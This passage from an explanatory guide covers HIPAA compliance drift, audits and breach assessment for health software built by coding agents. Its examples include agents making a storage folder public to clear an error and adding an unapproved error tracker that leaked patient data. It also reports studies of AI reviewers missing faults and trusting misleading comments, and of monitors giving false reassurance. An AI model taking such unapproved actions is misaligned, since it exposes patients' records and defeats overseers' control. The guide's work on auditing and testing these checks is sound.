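The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as evidence that the lighter review did no harm, and warn that counting reversals misses defects and incidents. The share fell even though reversals per developer rose 1.4 times, because total pull requests rose faster.

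The reversal rate is nearly useless for detecting privacy faults, because developers reverse a change when it breaks something they can see. If the portal sends appointments to an email company without a business associate agreement (BAA), the reminders still arrive on time and the tests still pass, so nobody sees a reason to reverse the change. Health Fitness Corporation took nearly three years to discover that search engines could reach its records, and its reversal rate would have looked normal throughout. A more useful measure is how many unapproved destinations the company finds in its outbound traffic, and how long each had been receiving data.

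The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets that made customer-support software, not health software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar strain on reviewers in open-source projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%.

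He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month. Both results suggest that review declines because of the volume of changes, not because reviewers trust AI-written code more. If so, telling reviewers to be more suspicious of agents won't help much unless the reviewers also have fewer changes to read.

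Who asks for the change also matters. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In a health company, a new developer with an agent may be the person least likely to know that the appointments table feeds three outside services.

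He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. One way is to sort changes by their effect on PHI, which could save review time. As a rough estimate, ten developers would produce about 440 pull requests a month at the April 2026 rate, and a fifteen-minute human review of each would take 110 hours. If 5% create a new flow or permission and need half an hour from each of two approvers, each approver would spend 11 hours a month on them. If another 25% work within an approved flow and need fifteen minutes each, they would take about 28 hours in total, or less than three per developer. Those percentages are guesses, and a company should replace them with its own after the first month. If the security official still can't keep up, the company should add new vendors more slowly instead of shortening the reviews.

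## How can an agent-built system be audited for compliance drift?

Approvals control only the changes that go through them. An administrator can still alter a setting in a vendor's console, a scanner can miss a destination, and a vendor can revise its list of covered features while the software stays the same. After a few months, the clinic's portal may differ from the one the security official approved. *Compliance drift* is the growing difference between a system's approved state and its actual state. To find it, a company has to write down the approved state, observe the actual one and compare them.

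### Five kinds of drift

| What drifts | Approved state | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure settings | Only signed-in patients can open their uploaded insurance cards | An agent made the folder public to clear an error |
| Data flows | Reminder emails contain four fields | A later change added the type of visit |
| Vendor coverage | Developers use Claude Code in the terminal, which the BAA covers | Two developers have moved to the VS Code extension, which it doesn't cover |
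| Permissions | The agent's account can't read production data | An administrator gave it access during an outage and never withdrew it |
| Documents | The risk analysis describes every system that holds ePHI | It is a year old and omits the new email service |

Code review catches only part of compliance drift. An administrator can grant access in the cloud provider's console without changing any code. Vendor coverage can drift without any action by the company, and a risk analysis becomes outdated even if the security official properly approved every change.

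One change can also cause several kinds of drift. If an agent adds an error tracker, the portal has a new data flow, the company may have no BAA for it, and the risk analysis is out of date. Signing a BAA with the vendor would not correct the risk analysis.

### The register of approved data flows

The approved state needs a single written home. For data flows, this is a register with one row for each flow. The declaration that the software company wrote for its new email service, Northmail, becomes a row like this:

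| Flow | Data | Source | Destination | Purpose | Contract | Safeguards | Owner | Approved | Last seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | First name, email, clinic name, appointment time | Appointments database | api.northmail.example | Remind patients the day before | BAA signed December 1; covers email sending | Encrypted connection; deletion after 7 days | Lead developer | December 4, change 2217 | March 14 |

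The last three columns are for the auditor. The owner is the person who can explain the flow after its original developer has left. The change number identifies the record of who approved the flow and why. The "last seen" date comes from the traffic logs, and an old date means the flow may no longer be needed.

Each purpose needs its own row in the register. If the company later uses Northmail for a newsletter, that is a separate flow, even if the data and destination are the same. The register should also list copies of patient data inside the company's cloud account, such as a nightly backup or reporting database, because the risk analysis has to cover them.

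When a company creates the register for a system that is already running, an agent can draft the rows, but a person still has to check each one against a contract and a purpose. Listing everything the system does today and marking it all as approved would approve every existing fault too.

### Collecting the actual state

No single source shows everything a system does with PHI, so the audit has to combine several.

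| Source | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud inventory | The servers, databases and storage folders in an account, with their settings | Systems in accounts that nobody listed; whether a folder contains PHI |
| Network logs | The destinations the portal contacted, when, and how much data it sent | The fields inside an encrypted connection; the purpose; requests from a patient's browser |
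| Infrastructure-as-code comparison | Settings that differ from the files that define them | Systems that no file defines; a dangerous setting that is also in the file |
| Dependency list | The outside libraries in the portal, including vendors' own | Whether the portal uses a library; calls to a vendor made without one |
| Vendor settings | The plan, active features, connectors and retention period | Developers' personal accounts; whether the BAA covers an active feature |
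| Agent session logs | The files the agent read, the commands it ran and the instructions it had | What the finished code does after release; sessions under other accounts |

A "no drift" result from an infrastructure comparison tool means only that the running system matches its files. If an agent edits a file to make a folder public and then deploys it, the tool still reports no drift. The auditor therefore also has to compare the files with the version that the security official approved.

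Network logs show where a system sends data but usually not which fields it sends, so they would show the portal contacting Northmail but not that it had started sending the type of visit. To see the fields, the team can run the same version on the staging system with invented patients and record the messages before they are encrypted. Thirty days of logs can also miss a report that the portal sends once a quarter.

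Vendor settings can also mislead because a feature may work without being covered by the BAA. In an API organisation that Anthropic has set up for PHI, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature, but it doesn't do this under zero data retention (ZDR). For example, the web fetch tool qualifies for ZDR and runs normally, but the BAA excludes it. Anthropic warns that "a request that succeeds isn't proof of coverage". Even the PHI organisation accepts requests that include Anthropic's browser tool, which the BAA doesn't cover.

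An agent can do much of the collecting and comparing, with the same separate read-only account and BAA check as a reviewing agent.

### Comparing 40 approved flows with 46 observed ones

Suppose the company audits the portal on March 15. The register lists 40 approved flows, and the auditor observes 46. Of these, 38 have the same data, source, destination and purpose as a row in the register.

| Result | Number | Share |
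|---|---|---|
| Observed and approved | 38 | 82.6% of observed flows |
| Observed but not approved | 8 | 17.4% of observed flows |
| Approved but not observed | 2 | 5% of approved flows |

An audit has to start from the observed traffic as well as from the register. An auditor who only looks for each registered flow in the running system finds 38 out of 40 and can report a 95% match, but misses the eight unapproved flows because they aren't in the register.

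The two unused flows also need attention. One might be the old email service, whose account the company can close before removing its row. The other might be a yearly export that wasn't due, and deleting its row would make the export look unapproved the next time it ran.

The 38 matches aren't necessarily lawful either. A match means only that the system does what the company approved, and the approval may rest on an expired BAA or a feature the vendor no longer covers. The auditor should check the contract column of all 40 rows against the vendors' current terms.

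### Tracing and fixing each difference

The auditor needs to find the change that created each unapproved flow. In Git, the usual system for recording code changes, `git log -S "northmail"` lists the changes that added or removed that word. From the change, the auditor can find the pull request, and then the prompt, the model and the approver if the company recorded them. If the destination doesn't appear in the code, someone may have set it up in a vendor's console, and the auditor has to check that vendor's log of administrative actions.

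In this example, the traces might lead to four different situations:

| Finding | Flows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The BAA covers the feature, but nobody registered the flow | 4 | Evaluate the flow, then approve it or stop it |
| An agent copied appointments to a second database in the company's own account | 1 | Check who had access, then delete or register the copy |
| The company has a BAA with the vendor, but it excludes the feature | 2 | Stop the flow and assess it as a possible breach |
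| The company has no BAA with the vendor | 1 | Stop the flow and assess it as a possible breach |

The 17.4% is therefore a poor measure of harm. Three of the eight flows may have disclosed PHI unlawfully, and each of those three might have carried a single record or every patient's records. The percentage is also easy to lower dishonestly. If the security official approved all eight flows on March 16, the next audit would find no unapproved flows, even though the same data would still be going to the same places.

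The company should first save the relevant logs, because some repairs destroy the evidence of what happened. This should take minutes and not delay stopping the flow of data. The company can then block the destination, remove the code and revoke the vendor's key. If the same model or context file produced other changes, the company should check those for the same fault. If the fault is in a setting, the company should fix both the running system and the file that defines the setting, because the next deployment would otherwise restore the fault.

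Afterwards, the security official updates the register and the risk analysis, where the new entry should cover the cause as well as the flow. If the scanner missed the destination because it didn't recognise a vendor's library, it may have missed other libraries too. A dated note of what the auditor compared, what differed and who fixed it also documents the evaluation that the Security Rule requires after operational changes.

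### What a clean sample of changes proves

The comparison finds only differences that exist on the day of the audit, so it misses an unapproved flow that an agent added in January and removed in February. It also doesn't show whether people are following the approval process. To check for both, the auditor can draw a random sample of past changes and examine each one in full.

If the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen changes and finds no faults, some of the unchecked changes may still be faulty. If 5% of all changes were faulty, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be about 4.6% (0.95^60), and it would be even lower at a higher fault rate.

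The *95% upper bound* is the fault rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of containing no faults. For a sample of *n* changes with no faults, it is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately 3/*n*.

| Changes checked, no faults found | Exact upper bound | Shortcut (3 ÷ *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The company's ten developers make about 5,300 changes a year, based on the earlier estimate of 440 pull requests a month. If an auditor samples 60 changes and finds no faults, about 260 of the year's changes could still be faulty. If the auditor samples 300 and finds none, about 50 could be. One fault in the sample of 60 raises the upper bound on the fault rate to about 7.7%.

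These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor would notice only half of them, a clean sample of 60 gives an upper bound of nearly 10% instead of 5%. The figures also assume that every change had the same chance of selection. An auditor can learn nothing from a sample of pull requests about changes that administrators made in a console, and can infer very little from a sample of the changes that developers chose to submit.

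With a simple random sample, the auditor also spends most of the time on harmless changes. If 5% of changes create a new flow or permission, a sample of 60 will contain about three of them. A better approach is to check every change in that class, about 22 a month at this company, and sample the rest. The auditor can then use the sample to test whether people and programs classify changes correctly, since a dangerous change in the wrong class could bypass the security official.

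### How long the evidence lasts

An auditor who wants to know why an agent added a vendor needs the session record, which may soon be unavailable. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. When the API is on, Claude Code sessions covered by the HIPAA configuration can be read for up to 30 days, according to Anthropic's coverage tables. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the API captures none of these sessions.

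| Record | How long it lasts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in the Compliance API | Up to 30 days in an organisation set up for HIPAA; none under ZDR | Excludes sessions that use an API key |
| Activity Feed in the Compliance API | 6 years | Contains no prompts or responses from chats |
| Session transcripts on the developer's computer | 30 days by default; adjustable | Unencrypted text that the developer can delete |
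| Documentation that HIPAA requires | 6 years from creation or from when it was last in effect | Doesn't clearly include raw logs |

The Activity Feed keeps records for six years, which matches HIPAA's retention period. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, it records who did what and when, such as logins, file uploads and administrative actions, but not the text of the conversation. The feed could therefore help show that a developer was signed in on January 11, but not that the agent opened a log of real appointments.

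Anthropic says the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting controls how long transcripts stay on the developer's machine. These transcripts exist even under ZDR, so they may be the only copy. A longer retention period preserves evidence, but it also keeps any PHI they contain on the machine for longer.

A company that audits once a year would find about eleven months of sessions gone. It can either audit at least monthly or export the sessions every week or so to its own storage, inside the compliance boundary. A failed export needs to trigger an alarm, because nobody can recover the missing sessions later.

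### Do raw logs count as documentation?

HIPAA's six-year retention rule may cover raw logs, such as records of every network connection and every line of an agent's session. That depends on what counts as an "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document.

On a broad reading, the organisation must keep the log for six years, because the audit controls standard requires it to record activity and a log is a written record of activity. On a narrow reading, the standard requires a working logging mechanism and someone to examine the results, but it doesn't require the organisation to document each event or keep the log for a set period.

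The narrow reading fits the text better, but a company can't safely delete everything after 30 days. HHS's OCR audit protocol calls for documentation of the activity records that the organisation reviewed and of who certified the review. The case for keeping logs is stronger when they bear on a possible breach. Under § 164.414(b), in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a covered entity or business associate has the burden of showing that an unlawful disclosure wasn't a breach or that it sent every required notice. The Privacy Rule separately requires covered entities to keep, for six years, enough documentation to meet that burden.

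A sensible compromise is to keep the register's old versions, the audit reports, the notes of log reviews, the change records and the log extracts behind each finding for six years. The company can delete the remaining raw logs sooner, on a schedule that it justifies in the risk analysis. Keeping all the raw logs for six years would add storage costs, and the session transcripts may contain a great deal of PHI that an intruder could steal.

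### What an outside auditor asks for

OCR's protocol dates from July 2018, before coding agents, but much of it applies to them without any change. These requests are the most relevant to drift:

| The protocol asks for | What the software company could produce |
|---|---|
| The current risk analysis and the one before it, or the two latest updates | Versions from before and after the coding agent arrived |
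| Procedures for technology change control, and records of major changes that affected ePHI | The approval records, including the one for Northmail |
| A list of all business associates, from which the auditor samples the agreements | The register's contract column and the signed BAAs |
| A list of default, shared and service accounts that can reach ePHI, with their approved access | The agent's account and its permissions |
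| Evidence that logging is on and that someone reviews the logs | Dated review notes and the system settings |
| The previous year's security incidents and breaches, by date, with the risk assessments | The assessment of each unapproved flow that disclosed PHI |

The auditor also asks how systems verify the identity of "a real person or an automated process", which is another reason to give the agent its own login. For business associates, the sample also includes subcontractors, whose agreements must be at least as strict as the business associate's agreement with the original covered entity. The protocol also requires the security official to be a "natural person", so a company can't give that job to an agent.

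Unless OCR specifies otherwise, its audit instructions require the versions of documents in use on the date of its notice, so a risk analysis that an organisation updates the following week doesn't count. Sending the entire policy manual won't help, because the auditor won't search it for the relevant page. An organisation that has no documentation for a request must say so in writing.

It is unclear how many companies will face such an audit. In the last completed round that HHS describes on its audit programme page, OCR audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017. For the business associates, it focused on risk analysis, risk management and breach notices to their clients (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016).

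OCR has given conflicting accounts of whether its next round of audits began in 2024. The programme page, last reviewed on December 31, 2024, says that OCR has initiated audits of 50 organisations, covering the Security Rule provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware. HIPAA Journal reported that Tim Noonan, an OCR deputy director, had confirmed that the audits started in December 2024. But OCR's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024 says that OCR initiated no audits that year "due to a lack of financial resources". OCR may have announced the round before sending the first notices, but none of these sources explains the difference.

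The HHS inspector general's 2024 report, *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, found that OCR's oversight of its HIPAA audits had not been effective at improving cybersecurity. It recommended extending the audits to physical and technical safeguards. A company that passed one of the older audits may therefore never have had its technical safeguards examined.

A software company is more likely to face these questions in an investigation than in a random audit. In 2024 OCR completed 1,370 investigations of complaints and required corrective action in 663 of them. It also completed 797 compliance reviews, which typically follow a reported breach or other incident. Investigators can request data, interview staff and visit the site. According to HIPAA Journal, OCR's report on that year's breaches listed log review, audit controls, risk analysis and risk management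 among the most common failings. The protocol is therefore useful for preparing for an investigation, even if OCR conducts no more random audits.

### When PHI has already left

An unapproved flow that sent PHI to an outside company needs a legal assessment as well as a repair. Under § 164.402 of the eCFR text, any use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is presumed to be a *breach*. The organisation can overcome that presumption only by showing a "low probability" that the PHI was compromised, based on at least four factors: the nature of the data, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

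The notification duties apply to *unsecured* PHI, meaning data that an unauthorised person could read. Encrypting the connection doesn't secure PHI sent to the wrong vendor, because the vendor decrypts the data on arrival.

The rule has three exceptions, and none fits a coding agent's mistakes well. One covers good-faith, unintentional use by a workforce member or another person acting under the organisation's authority, if no further unlawful disclosure follows. An agent isn't a person in this sense, and the data has usually gone to an outside company. Another covers accidental disclosure between two authorised people at the same organisation.

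The third exception applies if the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. An organisation might try to use it if an agent sent PHI to an AI vendor that had agreed to ZDR but not to a BAA. The argument is weak because the vendor can keep the data and has only promised not to. That promise is more useful as evidence under the four factors.

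### One unapproved flow, assessed

The flow to the vendor with no business associate agreement (BAA) can be traced to January 11, when an agent added an error tracker while fixing a crash. By March 15 the portal had sent the tracker 212 error reports, which contained the appointment records of 187 of the clinic's patients.

| Factor | What the company finds | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and extent of the PHI | Names, email addresses, appointment times and types of visit | Raises it: the records identify patients and hint at their conditions |
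| Who received it | An established software company with general confidentiality terms but no BAA | Lowers it somewhat, compared with an unknown recipient |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | The tracker's servers stored the reports; it isn't yet known whether its staff opened them | Raises it, unless access logs show that nobody looked |
| Mitigation | The company has blocked the flow and asked the tracker to delete the reports | Lowers it once the tracker confirms deletion in writing, including from backups |

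The result depends largely on what the tracker's maker can prove. If it supplies complete access logs and confirms the deletion, the software company has a reasonable case for a low probability of compromise. If it offers only general assurances about privacy, the presumption of breach stands and the disclosure is a breach. Signing a BAA with the maker now would cover future reports but wouldn't make the earlier ones lawful.

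Some AI vendors offer this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log of access to customers' content, including prompts and responses in Claude Code sessions. A company could use the log to help assess PHI that an agent sent to the model, but not PHI that the portal sent to an error tracker.

If the disclosure is a breach, § 164.410 requires the software company to notify the clinic without unreasonable delay, which MMG Fusion failed to do. The company has at most 60 days from discovery. Counting from March 15, the deadline is May 14, but the period may have started earlier because the law treats a breach as discovered on the first day the company knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the company had skipped a traffic comparison on February 1 that would have revealed the tracker, OCR could count from that date. The deadline would then be April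 2, 18 days after the audit.

An employee's knowledge also counts as the company's. If a developer saw patients' names in the tracker's dashboard in January and didn't recognize a problem, the company may already have discovered the breach. A warning in a coding agent's session log could help show what the company would have learned by reading the log, though the warning isn't itself an employee's knowledge.

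The software company should tell the clinic at once, before finishing the assessment. Its BAA requires a report even if the disclosure turns out not to be a breach, and many clinics will want a reporting deadline much shorter than 60 days. The clinic has its own 60 days to notify patients. If the software company is legally the clinic's agent, that period starts when the software company discovers the breach, so a report on day 59 would leave the clinic one day.

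The company's notice to the clinic must identify each affected patient as far as possible. The company must also give the clinic the information it needs for its patient letters, including what happened and when, the types of data involved, and what is being done in response. Because the breach affected 187 patients, the clinic can log it and report it to HHS within 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If it had affected 500 or more, the clinic would have to notify HHS at the same time as the patients. A breach affecting more than 500 residents of one state also requires a notice to the media there.

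The company can give the figure of 187 only because it saved the error reports before asking for their deletion. Without those reports or a log of the failed reminders, it might have to treat every patient with an appointment since January 11 as affected.

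## Can the automated checks themselves be trusted?

An audit depends on the programs that supply its evidence. If the scanner that lists the portal's outbound calls crashes and returns an empty list, the policy test for unregistered destinations finds nothing to reject and passes. The security official then sees a passing result even though the test checked no calls.

### A healthcare platform built by agents

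*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform where several checks failed like this. A healthcare practice uses it for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Coding agents wrote it for an operator who had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built it alone. She couldn't realistically review the code herself either, so she relied on tests, monitors and other agents.

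Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator in June and August 2026 and studied six months of project records, including decision logs, audit reports and incident records. Where possible, they checked her account against the records.

At the start of each session, the main coding agent reread a rulebook and lists of open tasks. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code. Each change then went through the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that hadn't seen the first agent's conversation. The operator then tried the change on a private staging system, and nothing reached production without her approval. She could also order wider audits by fresh agents, or ask models from several companies about a hard decision without showing them each other's replies.

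The agents could use the code, test data and staging systems, but the platform's design and file permissions prevented them from accessing production data. A faulty check could therefore let bad code through, but it couldn't give the agents access to real patient records.

When the operator confirmed a failure, she had an agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with four outside lists that nobody had consulted while building the checks. Two were lists of web and API security risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. The others were the CWE Top 25, a list of dangerous software weaknesses, and the relevant provisions of the HIPAA Security Rule. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82.1%.

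That is a good result for someone without training, though the models may have learned these public lists during their own training. The figure also doesn't show how well each check worked.

### Checks that gave false reassurance

Several backup monitors confirmed only that steps in the backup process had happened, not that the backup was usable. A similar monitor in the clinic's portal might confirm every night that a new backup file had appeared, even if the file contained no appointments. A better check restores the backup to an isolated machine and counts the appointments in it.

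One audit on the platform stopped running without reporting a failure. An operator who is told only about problems can't tell whether an audit found none or has stopped running.

A third fault was that a report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. Suppose the clinic's portal should run 120 checks each night, but one night only 108 return a result and 105 pass. The report would show a pass rate of about 97%, although only 87.5% of the scheduled checks passed.

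| Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 105 of the 108 that reported | 97.2% |
| 105 of the 120 expected | 87.5% |

The higher pass rate, 105 of 108, leaves out 12 checks that may have crashed or never started. The lower one, 105 of 120, counts them all as failures, though some might have passed. Leaving out missing checks can make a crash look like an improvement. If the three failing checks had also crashed, the report would show 105 passes out of 105, or 100%. It is clearer to report all three counts (105 passed, 3 failed, 12 missing), and safer to hold any release that depends on a missing check.

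In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure. It repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group, so it can show that automated checks fail but not how often. Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform complied with HIPAA, and they acknowledge that the account may be too favourable because of the operator's role in creating both the system and its oversight. The builder and the reviewing agents were all Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots.

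### An agent that audits other agents

The health technology company whose four layers of defence Maiti described also used an AI agent to audit its fleet. The audit agent logged in to all nine machines and looked for exposed keys, loose file permissions, inconsistent settings and missing safety instructions. Its first audit, on March 11, 2026, produced four high-severity findings:

- One agent's shell file, which runs when a command-line session starts, contained 12 keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon Bedrock.
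- Any program on that machine could read the configuration file that held its agent's stored credentials.
- A second machine had the same problem with its configuration file.
- A third machine's shell file contained an Amazon Bedrock key.

Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity, but Maiti found that the machines' configurations had diverged. Some ran version 20.0.0 of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, while others ran 22.22.1, and some had security controls that others lacked. A clean result on one machine was therefore weak evidence about the others.

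Automated procedures fixed all four high-severity problems the same day. They removed the keys from the shell files after saving backups, corrected the file permissions and checked the result. But Maiti doesn't report replacing the keys. If they weren't replaced, anyone who had already copied one could still use it, and the backups would still contain working keys. Maiti also doesn't report testing how many problems the audit agent missed.

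The audit agent needed remote access to every machine, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet. Maiti restricted its account and recorded its actions in a log that the agent couldn't change or delete. Maiti accepts that this doesn't solve the problem, and suggests either using ordinary scanners instead of an agent or splitting scanning and repair between separately authorised systems.

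The clinic's software company could combine these suggestions. An ordinary program with read-only access would scan production and pass only setting names and results to an agent, so that patient records stay away from the model's host. A person would hold the account used to make repairs.

### How often AI reviewers miss faults

No published study appears to have measured how well AI reviewers find HIPAA faults in code. The nearest evidence on privacy concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) collected 1,951 labelled GDPR violations from 15 open-source Android projects and tested how well eight language models and three other methods could identify the article that the code violated.

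The best methods named the right article on their first answer for 17.4% of whole files and 61.6% of individual lines that already contained a violation. Reviewers normally start with whole files, so the lower figure is closer to real work. However, the models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and naming the right article is harder than noticing a violation.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Logging*, tested eight models on 101 real flaws in code that writes logs, the kind of code that would expose forty patients' appointments to a coding agent. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models correctly identified 0% to 36% of leaks of users' private data and 0% to 25% of cases where the code failed to mask sensitive details. They did better with leaked passwords and keys, at 15% to 75%. The test was strict, because an answer counted only if it named the exact pattern.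 It had only 11 leaks of private data, and the models were small or old.

Newer models have done better on general security flaws and bugs. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on confirmed flaws from Airbnb's own code, giving them either the pull request that introduced a flaw or a copy of the code that contained one. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on changes that had introduced flaws in Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) and *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked how well agents find software bugs in general.

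| Test | Share of known faults found |
|---|---|
| Airbnb, 40 pull requests, three models | 17.5% to 52.5% |
| Airbnb, 49 copies of the code, three models | 36.7% to 71.4% |
| Firefox, OpenSSL and others, 265 flaws, eight models | 32.5% to 78.1% |
| Bugs that people found before merging, best agent | 79.6% |
| Bugs that people found after merging, best agent | 64.2% |
| CR-Bench, strongest agents | about 33% |
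| CR-Bench, Gemini Code Assist (a commercial product) | 8.1% |

The tests used different faults and scoring rules, so the models can't be ranked by comparing rows. Progress is clearer within a single test. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. But the best of the eight models, Grok 4.6, still missed more than a fifth of the flaws.

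The models also found only about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. Sending an appointment to the wrong vendor is more like a logic error, because the program runs exactly as written. But all nine projects were systems software in C, C++ or Rust, so the figures may not apply to a clinic's web portal.

Small changes can be especially risky. In the Airbnb test, Claude Opus 4.7 reported no problems in 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that this happened mostly with small edits, such as a new dependency or a changed configuration file. Adding an error tracker to the portal could look like the same kind of edit.

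A reviewer can also find the right file and still miss the flaw. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who fixed that problem might wrongly conclude that the file was safe.

Neither of these security studies measured false alarms, which matter just as much in daily use. Suppose 4 of the company's 440 monthly pull requests contain a privacy fault. A reviewer that finds 75% of faults catches 3 of them. If it also flags 10% of the harmless pull requests, it raises about 44 false alarms, so only 3 of its roughly 47 alarms are real. A team that sees this every month will probably start ignoring the alarms.

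Traditional scanners aren't a reliable fallback. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that they missed most of the insecure code written by AI, and that their warnings were barely better than chance at identifying insecure code.

### Testing the checks

A check that has never raised an alarm may be working, or it may be unable to raise one. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had known failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests caught them. This is called *fault seeding*. The clinic's software company could do it on the staging system, with invented patients:

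| Check | Fault to plant | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound-call scanner | A vendor's library sends an email address to an unregistered service | The scanner blocks the merge |
| Login test | A patient page opens without a login | The test raises an alarm |
| Log scanner | An error message contains an invented patient's name | The scanner reports the line |
| Backup test | A backup has an empty appointments table | The restore test fails |
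| Nightly summary | Someone switches off one check | The summary lists it as missing |

The company should repeat the exercise whenever a check changes, and vary the faults. If a scanner catches 20 out of 20 varied examples of one kind of fault, it could still miss up to about 14% of such faults, by the same 95% confidence calculation used for a clean sample of changes.

Fault seeding covers only the faults someone thought of. The compliance software company Vanta met this problem in *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), which tested code by Claude models against SOC 2, a security standard for service companies. Vanta first checked 16 programs for four insecure acts and found none. After adding five more kinds of fault, it found three real flaws in the same programs. One let anyone download users' files, and another returned every stored name and email address.

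Vanta's first-pass scorer, which searched the code for text patterns, also differed from an AI grader on 27 of 216 judgments. The scorer was stricter in 21 of those, often because it missed a sound safeguard written in an unusual way. In a later program, the scorer passed a database that was set to discard its data when deleted outside production, because the program calculated that setting instead of stating it. Vanta therefore recommends auditing a scanner's passes as carefully as its failures.

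**Proving that each check ran** requires a fixed list of expected checks, stored where the coding agent can't edit it. Each check should record when it started and finished, which version of the portal it examined and how many items it covered. A separate program compares these records with the list and raises an alarm if one is missing or late. It should also flag a count of zero. For example, the portal always makes some outbound calls, so a scanner that finds none has probably failed.

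Independent reviewers help, but less than their number suggests. The four best models in the test by Yang and colleagues came from four companies, and each missed about a quarter of the flaws. If their errors had been unrelated, all four would have missed only about one flaw out of 265. Instead, all four missed the same 24, and the other four models caught only one of those.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar pattern in language tasks. Nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A second model is still worth using for risky changes, but a third or fourth model adds less than a different kind of evidence, such as a record of the portal's traffic.

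A reviewing agent's independence also depends on what it reads. Some agents in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* trusted misleading descriptions or comments in the code. The reviewing agent should therefore use the code itself to list the recipients of patient data before reading the data-flow declaration.

A rule against automatic repairs on unconfirmed alarms would have prevented the most serious incident on the healthcare platform. Suppose a monitor reports the clinic's reminder job as stalled because it is taking longer than usual. If the monitor restarts the job, patients may get a second reminder, and another restart may send a third. A person who first checked whether messages were still going out would see that they were and leave the job alone.

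Agreement between agents doesn't confirm a finding either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to challenge the claim, all agreed that OpenSSL had a particular flaw. One practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. The company should likewise reproduce the fault on staging or find it in the traffic records before changing production.

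If patient data is leaving the system, more of it may get out while the company waits for confirmation. An egress allowlist reduces that risk by blocking unregistered destinations without anyone having to judge an alarm. Automatic checks can still hold a release. If the company allows an automatic repair, such as restarting a crashed server, the program should try only once and then call a person.
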